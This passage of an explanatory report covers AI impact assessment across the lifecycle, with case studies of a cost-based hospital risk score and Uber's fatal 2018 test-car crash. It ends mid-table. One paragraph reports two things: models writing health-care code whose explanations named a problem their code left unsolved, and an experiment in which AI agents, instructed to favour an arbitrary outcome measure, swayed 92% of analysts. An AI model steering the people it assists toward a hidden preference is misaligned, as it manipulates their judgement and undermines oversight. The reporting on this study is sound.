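# Impact assessment across the AI lifecycle: unintended harms and when they could have been foreseen

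## What an impact assessment is and which stages it can cover

An AI impact assessment is a documented inquiry into whom an AI system might harm, how severe and how likely that harm is, and what the organisations behind the system will do about it. Companies and public bodies carry out these assessments because AI systems sometimes unintentionally injure people, deny them help or damage their reputation. When that happens, the question is whether someone could have foreseen the harm, and at what point.

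In August 2020 thousands of British students protested against an algorithm the government had used to predict their A-level results. The pandemic had stopped the exams, which largely determine university places. The algorithm gave 40% of students lower grades than expected and affected poorer students disproportionately, as Buçinca, Pham and colleagues recount in *AHA!* (2023), and the government withdrew the grades. Presumably nobody in government had intended this harm. Whether staff could have foreseen and prevented it depends on what they knew or could have found out before releasing the grades, and on whether any of them had the power to withhold the grades.

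### Models and systems

"The AI" can mean a model or a system, and a harm may lie in one but not the other. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched research papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents and found no consistent distinction between the two terms. They propose that a model consists of its architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) and its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

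On a shopping site that recommends products, a model estimates which goods a customer would like. The system also collects the customer's clicks as they happen and applies business rules, such as paid promotions, that determine what appears on the screen. If a promotion rule kept pushing diet pills at teenagers, a test of the model's estimates would not reveal the problem, because the fault is in the rule. When tracing harm, it makes sense to count thresholds and the people who operate the system as parts of it too.

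*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, a 2026 paper on auditing in the Global South, warns that "a system is not yet an impact". On that view, the most informative measure is what happened to the people the system scored, flagged or advised, but hardly anybody collects such data.

### The stages of the lifecycle

The AI lifecycle is the sequence of stages from the choice of a problem to the retirement of the system. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, gives a standard list of these stages in its *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and notes that they often repeat and need not come in order. Two organisations usually share the work: the developer, which builds the model or system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work or service. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four groups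 within these organisations: leaders, who set goals; designers, who turn goals into technical problems; engineers, who prepare data and train models; and staff who test the result and fit it into existing work. The imaginary loan-approval system used as a running example in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) shows what these people decide.

The first stage is problem formulation. Leaders decide whether the organisation needs an AI system and whether it would improve on existing practice. Designers then turn the aim into something a model can predict. For example, a lender wants to know who can afford a debt, but no database records that, so the designers might use whether a person repaid an earlier loan instead. They can make this substitution before any engineering begins, and every later stage builds on it.

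When assembling the data, engineers and designers choose whose records to collect and what to record about each person. They might include everyone in the state, only past applicants, or people with credit cards. Often they use a dataset that somebody else compiled and inherit that person's choices. Repayment records exist only for people who have borrowed money.

In training, engineers choose a type of model and an objective, which is the quantity that training increases or decreases, such as the average error over all borrowers. They typically train several versions and keep the best.

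Testing uses records that the engineers held back. With 1,000 borrowers, they might train on 600, compare versions on another 100 and keep 300 for the final test. The engineers and the testing staff have to decide which errors count, because applicants fear being wrongly refused while lenders fear unpaid loans, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. They also have to decide which groups of applicants to report results for separately.

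At release, the developer or the lender sets the score, between 0 and 1, above which the screen shows a recommendation to approve. They also design that screen and decide whether a refused applicant can contest the result. Once the system is in use, loan officers make the decisions. They may follow the recommendation, overrule it, or gradually stop looking at anything else. The applicants they see may differ from the people in the training data.

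Monitoring means recording how the system behaves over time and responding to what the records show. Kim and colleagues have their interviewers ask leaders who is accountable for monitoring and what would make them shut the system down. Tests before release cannot replace monitoring, because problems can develop while the system is in use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points to data drifting away from the training data, and to feedback between people and the system that amplifies a bias.

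Retirement is an easy stage to forget. Kim and colleagues' scheme ends at monitoring, although one of the two systems they tried it on, a tool for tagging business documents, was already out of service. The OECD includes retirement and notes that the decision to retire a system can come at any time during operation. The deployer's leaders would normally make that decision, and they also have to settle what replaces the system and what happens to people it has already judged wrongly.

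Kim and colleagues made a grid of roles and lifecycle stages but left the cells empty, because responsibility is divided differently from system to system. Anyone trying to work out who could have known about a harm has to fill in the grid for each case.

### Seven sources of harm

The stage matters because the same problem can have different causes. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The model had too few examples of women who had heart attacks, so it improves when she adds more and retrains it. Her colleague has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, and it rates few women highly. He also adds more women, but nothing changes because the model learned from human assessors' ratings, and more ratings from the same assessors only repeat their judgement.

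In the 2021 version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag name seven sources of harm and call each a "bias", mostly because that is the usual term in the field. The categories overlap and match the stages of the AI lifecycle only roughly.

| Source of harm | Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Problem formulation, data | Accurate data carry an existing injustice or stereotype into the model | Language data tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men |
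| Representation bias | Data | The sample holds too few of the people on whom the system will be used | About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a large image collection, came from the United States and 1% from China |
| Measurement bias | Problem formulation, data | The recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the real one, or a worse one for some groups | Arrests stand in for crime, though police watch some neighbourhoods more closely |
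| Aggregation bias | Training | One model covers groups for whom the same input means different things | A general tool reads a local rapper's lyrics as threats |
| Learning bias | Training | A modelling choice widens gaps in performance | Privacy-protecting training weakens the influence of groups with little data |
| Evaluation bias | Testing | The test data or the metric do not reflect the people in real use | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks |
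| Deployment bias | Release, use | People use the output for something other than its purpose, or misread it | A score for the risk of reoffending helps to set the length of a sentence |

Suresh and Guttag also write the process as a chain of functions, which shows how the heart-attack and hiring cases differ. *X* stands for the characteristics of interest and *Y* for the outcome. A sampling function *s* selects the smaller group in the dataset from the target population. The functions *r* and *t* map *X* and *Y* to their measurable stand-ins, *X′* and *Y′*. Training yields a function *f* from *X′* to *Y′*, although the designers wanted one from *X* to *Y*. In testing, a function *k* computes the score. In use, a function *h* combines the prediction for a new person *x* with outside information *z* to give the decision, *d* = *h*(*f*(*x*), *z*). Collecting more data changes *s*, so it fixed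 the heart-attack model but could not fix the hiring model, whose fault was in *t*. Deployment bias arises in *h*, which depends on institutions and human decision-makers, so a developer who tests only *f* will not find it.

The scheme suits systems that predict one thing about one population. It suits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot has no single predicted outcome or user group fixed in advance. None of the seven sources belongs to the monitoring or retirement stage, though Suresh and Guttag point out that decisions made with a model change the world that later data come from.

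### Where impact assessment comes from and how it proceeds

AI impact assessments grew out of earlier assessments of environmental, social, human rights and privacy effects, according to *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023). The review quotes the International Association for Impact Assessment, which says the point is to consider a proposal's consequences "while there is still an opportunity to modify" or abandon it. In 2018 Dillon Reisman and colleagues proposed an algorithmic impact assessment modelled on environmental ones, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Organisations first treated such assessments as an extension of their privacy and data protection reviews, and only later as a separate task, according to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides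 and colleagues, 2024).

The environmental model of impact assessment fits AI imperfectly. Unlike a motorway, an AI system may get new data, new users and a new model within months of approval. Guidance for AI therefore puts more weight on repeating the assessment than on a single report before construction starts.

Stahl and colleagues found 38 published methods for AI impact assessment by August 2021. Some were short blog posts, others spreadsheets or long manuals, and their content and structure overlapped only partly. An international standard has since appeared. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), treats the assessment as a formal, documented process by which an organisation considers the effects of its AI on individuals, groups and societies. The names of the steps vary, but their order is roughly the same.

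Assessors first set the scope, which ISO/IEC allow to be the entire system or one component. Bogucka and colleagues see growing agreement that assessors should assess a specific use, though specialists still dispute how much of the lifecycle to include. A short preliminary assessment can establish whether a system needs a full one. Assessors then list the people the system affects. For a hiring tool, the list would include the applicant and the hiring manager, as well as those affected less directly, such as the applicant's family and future applicants.

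The assessors then look for harms to each group. A system can harm people by denying them something, such as a loan or a job, or by demeaning them, for example by repeating a stereotype. Buçinca and colleagues make a grid of groups of people and kinds of error, then have paid participants and a language model describe what each error would do to each group. Together, the participants and the model produced a more varied list than either did alone. Nine specialists who reviewed the results found harms they believed they would have missed, but some noted that the method gives them a lot to read, even though it leaves them less to imagine for themselves.

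Severity has a fairly settled meaning. *Anticipate impacts*, the Alan Turing Institute's guide for project teams, takes it from the United Nations principles on business and human rights: how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches, and how far they can be restored to their earlier position. Likelihood is a separate estimate, and it is unreliable before anyone has used the system. The team then writes a plan of measures and assigns each one to someone. A person with authority decides whether to go ahead, change the project or drop it.

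Review is the last stage of one assessment and the start of the next. A reassessment trigger is a change that should prompt an organisation to consider a new assessment. The triggers ISO/IEC list include a different use or group of users, new data, changed performance and new law. ISO/IEC say the organisation should finish the new assessment before making the change.

How well impact assessments prevent harm is uncertain. Bogucka and colleagues note that few organisations publish tests of their templates, so evidence of effectiveness is scarce. The EU AI Act nevertheless requires certain deployers to carry out an assessment before they first use a system.

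### Assessment, evaluation and audit

A model evaluation is narrower than an impact assessment. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) describes evaluations as structured procedures that generate evidence about a system's properties, such as the rate at which the loan model wrongly turns down young applicants. An impact assessment uses evaluations, but it also has to address how many young people will apply, how a refusal would affect them, and whether the lender should go ahead. The terms are not used consistently, however. The same paper uses "evaluation" even for social impacts, to match usage in computer science.

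An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated expectations in order to hold somebody to account. *Impact Matters!* (2026) adopts a definition that requires an audit to be independent but allows people inside or outside the organisation to carry it out before, during or after deployment. Kim and colleagues place audits mainly after deployment and associate them with outcomes and penalties. They reserve "assurance" for a more constructive check of both process and outcomes at every stage. Purpose is therefore a better way than timing to tell an audit from an impact assessment, which looks for harms in order to inform a decision about a project that can still change. An auditor might, for instance, check whether the lender carried out the measures it promised in its own assessment.

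### Unintended and foreseeable harm

Unintended harm is harm that neither the developer nor the deployer of a system meant to cause. It includes harm from users who misuse the system, even deliberately. Harm can be unintended even if someone expected it, because a company can know that some customers will be harmed without wanting them to be.

Misuse may be predictable. ISO/IEC call misuse reasonably foreseeable when the developer or provider did not intend it but it can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users", and they mention children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Interaction with other systems can also lead to predictable misuse. The OECD asks for safeguards against both intentional and unintentional misuse.

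The draft standard also refers to "reasonably foreseeable impacts", but its list of terms does not define them. A workable test is whether the information existed at the time, someone in the project had it or could have got it, and that person could have acted on it.

The first part guards against hindsight. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) sorts information by when it becomes available. At the design stage, a team knows its training data, the intended use and the documented limits of the model. At release, it learns who the users are and which other systems are involved. It sees how people actually use the system, and receives complaints and incident reports, only once the system is in operation. A design-stage assessment should be judged only on the information available at that stage. That information must also point to the harm, because a harm is not expected merely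 because someone can imagine it. Buçinca and colleagues' method produced 4,113 descriptions of harm for five situations.

The phrase "could have got it" is there because an organisation might otherwise excuse itself by not looking. Buçinca and colleagues observe that anticipating harm most often falls to engineers or project managers without training or time for it, and that even motivated ones may miss consequences for people unlike themselves. The phrase has limits, since it is fair to expect an organisation to run a test on records it already holds, but usually not to carry out a ten-year study.

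The third part requires the power to act as well as knowledge. An engineer who notices a fault but cannot delay the release can at least warn someone who can, and the question then applies to the person they warned.

Suppose a developer trains the loan model on borrowers in Boston, and the lender then uses it in Indianapolis, where it wrongly refuses many creditworthy applicants. If the lender never mentioned Indianapolis, the engineers could not have expected the harm during training. The lender's managers could have foreseen it at release, because they knew where they were going to use the model. They could have asked whose records the model was trained on, tested it on local records, and postponed the launch.

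## A health-care risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Their paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, October 2019), found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The model did not use race, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, and American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

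The paper did not name the product. According to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, it was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of the insurance group UnitedHealth. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools like this to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### From benefit to need, and from need to cost

The hospitals wanted to fill places in "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so they should go to the patients who would benefit most. Finding those patients is hard, because it requires estimating how each person would fare with and without the programme. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the usual shortcut is to assume that the patients with the greatest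 needs will benefit most.

Developers still had to predict need. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to the US Senate, points out that health datasets contain no variable called "future health needs". They do contain costs, so developers predicted those instead. The choice had some merit because sick people generally cost more, insurers record spending carefully, and the programmes exist partly to save money.

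At the hospital in the study, the model predicted each patient's total medical spending for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medication and detailed costs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who decided whether to suggest enrolment.

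Spending depends on access to treatment as well as on illness. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poor patients may still lack transport or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and Black patients trust the health system less on average. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

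Two hypothetical patients, Anna and Ben, have the same four chronic illnesses, equally severe. Anna lives near a hospital, sees two specialists and has a planned operation, so her care costs $12,000 a year. Ben works shifts, has no car and misses appointments, and his care costs $7,000. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, Anna gets a nurse and Ben doesn't, even if the model predicts both costs exactly. Ben would have to become much sicker before his predicted cost matched Anna's. A model that predicted the number of illnesses would rank them equally.

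Removing race from the inputs doesn't help Ben, because the model still uses his low past costs and short list of procedures. If Black patients are more often in his position, the model will rank them too low as a group. Suresh and Guttag call this measurement bias.

### What the hospital's records showed

Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, so researchers have to probe them from outside. Obermeyer and colleagues instead got access through a customer, a large academic hospital that held the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later health records. The team also knew which quantity the model predicted. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis, and no confidentiality agreement restricted what they could report.

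The study's main sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Many appeared in more than one year, which gave 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients.

Among patients with risk scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Diagnosis counts can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, but laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

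Costs looked quite different. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. With *R* for the score, *C* for the next year's cost and *H* for the number of chronic illnesses, the result is:

*E*[*C* | *R*, Black] ≈ *E*[*C* | *R*, White]

*E*[*H* | *R*, Black] > *E*[*H* | *R*, White]

At a given score, the two groups had about the same average cost (the first line) but different average levels of illness (the second). This is possible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. When the researchers also held the specific illnesses constant, the gap was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

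Black patients in the sample were much sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.90 active illnesses against 1.20. Their average risk scores were only slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th, and their average costs were $8,442 against $7,540. Someone who compared only average scores and costs would have missed the problem, and might have concluded that the model favoured Black patients.

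To show how the gap affected places on the programme, the researchers simulated a correction. They compared White patients above the 97th-percentile line with Black patients below it and swapped the two wherever the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is not a forecast for a better model, because the swaps used illness recorded in the same year that a model would have to predict.

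 Changing the quantity that the model predicts is a more realistic test.

The researchers therefore trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest, again without race as an input. The models differed only in their target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
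|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target only modestly affected how much cost or illness each model captured, but it nearly doubled the Black share of the group. Even a hospital concerned only with its budget had a reason to predict avoidable costs (the middle row) instead of total costs. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home.

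Doctors made the final decision on enrolment, but their judgement barely changed the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

The study measured who got help but did not follow the people left out. How much their health suffered depends on how well the programmes work, which is disputed. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, cite some randomised trials in which care management greatly reduced emergency visits and hospital stays and others in which it did not, including a well-known trial of the Camden Coalition's programme.

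### The manufacturer's response

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two sides then tried replacing future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, while keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The researchers agreed to keep working with the company without pay, hoping to get a better target into a later version.

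The company was less accommodating in public. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reported that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems select patients using much more than cost. UnitedHealth said the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was accurate, but the complaint was about using the model to find people who needed care. New York's financial regulator and health commissioner told UnitedHealth to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it.

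Milliman, which sells a competing set of risk models, began checking them for this kind of bias (Milliman, 2020). But Obermeyer told the Senate in 2024 that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers still sold cost predictions as measures of "health risks" or "health needs".

### Choosing a target since then

Some health systems now predict something other than cost. The University of California, Davis, built a care-management model that predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits over the next 12 months. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how its team looked for bias by comparing predicted with actual visits across racial groups, genders and neighbourhoods. The target is probably better than cost, but the check resembles the one that the cost model passed. It can show that the model predicts visits badly for some group,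 but not that visits are a poor measure of that group's needs.

Newer methods examine the target itself. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a metric called AEquity, which compares how readily a model can learn from different groups' data. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed between Black and White patients by 0.47 when total cost defined the risk. When the number of chronic conditions defined it, the difference was not statistically significant, though racial differences remained significant among low-risk patients. Developers could therefore use the metric to compare targets before choosing one.

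*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test of whether an algorithm predicts what its designers intended. The paper notes that an algorithm can be fair between groups by a given criterion and still predict the wrong thing. If an algorithm fails the test, its designers should reconsider how they formulated the problem, even if it passed their fairness checks. They should also examine its inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the care-management case to examine how the choice of risk factors affects which patients are selected when the target is a biased proxy.

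Sheth and colleagues returned to the first substitution, the use of need in place of benefit. They studied 9,266 adults in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. The other switched to ranking them by how much care management would reduce that risk. After the switch, there were 92.4 fewer of these visits and stays per 1,000 member-months than under risk ranking (95% confidence interval 72 to 113), and the effect was similar across racial groups.

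This is encouraging, but the clinics were not randomly assigned, and some of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that provided the care. Both groups also drew their patients from the 30% with the highest predicted risk, so the new method could not help a patient whom the risk model had wrongly ranked low. *Learning Who Benefits Most* (2026) proposes a system to guard against a related mistake, inferring need merely from the services a patient already receives. The system estimates need without using the patient's current care as a direct predictor.

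Developers may increasingly leave the choice of target to a language model. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for health care, child welfare and employment. They studied a different problem from the use of cost as a proxy. Patients who received extra care may have stayed well because of it, so past records make them look as if they never needed it. Under suitable conditions, one remedy is to train only on patients who did not receive the extra care.

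Without a hint, the first six models tested never addressed this problem in the health-care task, and five newer models addressed it in 2% of their responses. In 40% of the newer models' responses, the explanation included the problem but the code did not solve it. Prompts that specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure raised success to 99–100%. Human review may not catch the remaining failures. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which experimenters instructed expert analysts' AI agents to favour a randomly assigned outcome measure, and 92% of the analysts chose that measure.

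Among US hospitals that use machine learning, the share that assessed their models for bias rose from 45% in 2023 to 56.9% in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. Checking for accuracy was more common, rising from 62.6% to 70.7%, but the cost model would have passed an accuracy check.

### Rules for health-care algorithms

In 2024 the US federal health department, HHS, issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* explains that the prohibition covers the use of AI and clinical algorithms. A federal court struck out the provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but HHS (2026) described the rule's core protections as still in effect.

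The agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, also said that private insurers offering Medicare plans should make sure an algorithm does not perpetuate or worsen bias before they use it, according to the memo quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*.

In July 2026 HHS removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which apply to organisations that receive its funding. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a racial group, whether or not anyone intended it. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit services for older people, reported that the change took effect immediately and without public consultation. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. Its announcement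 does not mention algorithms, but a cost score that leaves out race is a clear example of a disparity without intent. Patients passed over by such a score would now probably find it harder to get help from HHS under Title VI.

Obermeyer proposed to the Senate that public insurance programmes use their purchasing power by paying only for algorithms whose developers state plainly what the algorithms predict. He also proposed that the programmes have the algorithms tested on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. A company could still sell an algorithm that predicts cost, but could not describe it as predicting need.

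### Who could have seen it first

The harm was foreseeable at problem formulation, when the developers chose future spending as the target. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a 1997 book chapter showing that less is spent on Black patients at the same level of need, and say that researchers had known this for at least two decades. The developers could have predicted the direction of the error from that literature alone, before training a model, and measured its size once they had a model to test.

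Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because the model predicted cost well, and about equally well for both groups. The industry's own evaluation would have missed it too, since the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms in 2016 by how accurately they predicted cost. Somebody had to ask whether people who need care always receive it, and a specialist in access to health care could have answered.

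*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists, compliance staff and clinicians may all have lacked the knowledge to spot the problem. Some were better placed to spot it than others, though. A doctor sees one patient at a time and would struggle to notice that a whole group's scores were too low. The manufacturer could choose another target, and its later replication shows that it could compare illness at equal scores once somebody asked. At release, the hospital's managers could have asked what the score predicted before letting it fill places automatically. After a year or two of use, they also had the records that Obermeyer and colleagues used to find the gap.

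## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed her. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. Her death had several causes, whereas the care-management score went wrong mainly because of one decision, to use cost as the target.

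The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes but does not decide legal liability. Most of what follows comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), for which Uber supplied the car's recorded data.

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes around a fixed test route and was travelling at about the speed limit of 45 mph.

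### The last six seconds

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. It then failed to classify her correctly or predict her path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
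| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking for one second |
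| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounds an alert, plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | – | – | Impact at about 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a "goal" that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever Herzberg's classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, which it usually assumed was standing still. If the classification held for a moment, the software could calculate some movement, but it then assumed she was travelling along the lane like a car, when she was actually walking across it. For about four seconds, therefore, the software kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way.

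### The decisions behind the collision

Uber's engineers had not included crossing a road away from a marked crossing among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one, so the missing goal and the discarded positions made each other worse.

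The engineers had also restricted emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required the car to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared, or to increase its braking faster than a set rate, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber feared that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the car braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

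Volvo had built collision warning and automatic emergency braking into the car, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered these features incompatible with Uber's system, because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told the NTSB that this allowed it to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people per car.

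### How the decisions combined

Removing the one-second pause alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and its recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. The distance a car needs to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes, is

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. At the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, the car needed about 27 metres. At the 9 metres per second squared that police found it could achieve on that road, it needed about 21. The limit on how fast braking could increase was tighter still, since the car would have taken 1.4 seconds just to reach 7. Without the pause, the software would simply have moved on to the alert and the gentle slowdown a second earlier.

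Volvo's own automatic braking would have had a better chance of avoiding Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 versions of her walk, with small differences in speed and angle. The braking began 1.4 seconds before the time of the original impact. In 17 versions the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it overstates how well the system would have performed. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the test on a closed track with a real XC90 and a motorised dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

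An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death too. Herzberg would have been in plain view from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car left a bend. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time.

The death probably required three things to coincide, which were disabled automatic brakes on the Volvo, an inattentive operator, and software that could not follow a woman walking across a road. Uber could justify disabling the brakes because a trained operator was watching the road, and could justify leaving that operator alone in the car because the tablet had made the second operator's job easier. Each argument is reasonable separately, but together they left Vasquez's attention as the only protection against a software mistake, and Uber did little to check that she was paying attention.

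### The inattentive operator

Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She did so 23 times in the three minutes before the impact. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data show no such activity. Her lawyers later said, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a company phone, which would also mean she was not watching the road.

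The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. Researchers have found this in aviation, air traffic control and simulated industrial work. Improving a system can therefore make its human supervisor less reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. She broke a rule she knew, but Uber had also given her a task people are known to do badly.

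### Uber, Arizona and the courts

The group developing Uber's cars had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager working only on safety. Those duties fell to the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. Uber had a drug-testing policy but applied it sporadically, and Vasquez had never taken a test. The NTSB found no sign that she was impaired, but cited the missing tests as evidence that the company did not enforce its own rules. The test cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

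The Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture.

It also named Herzberg's decision to cross there as a factor. Signs directed pedestrians to the crossing about 115 metres away, and her blood contained enough methamphetamine to impair her judgement. But a decorative brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath, and the city replaced it with rocks after the crash. A car on public roads has to cope with people who cross in the wrong place, including people who are impaired.

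Arizona's transport department was last on the list of contributors. In 2015 the governor had allowed companies to test self-driving cars as long as a person inside or outside the vehicle could direct it if necessary. Uber did not have to apply for permission or explain how it would keep operators attentive. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test in Arizona under the same conditions.

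By contrast, Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance, which the Tempe crash influenced, asked companies testing above 25 mph to use either two operators or one with enhanced training. The scheme was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied. Officials asked each for more information before granting a permit.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reported that her lawyer had said the crash was "not a question of if but when" and had asked the court to consider Uber's share of the blame.

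### What a test of the perception model would have missed

The perception model, which detects and classifies objects, is only one part of the driving system. Suppose engineers had tested it alone, on recordings of people crossing a road at night.

| Fact about the crash | Would the test have shown it? |
|---|---|
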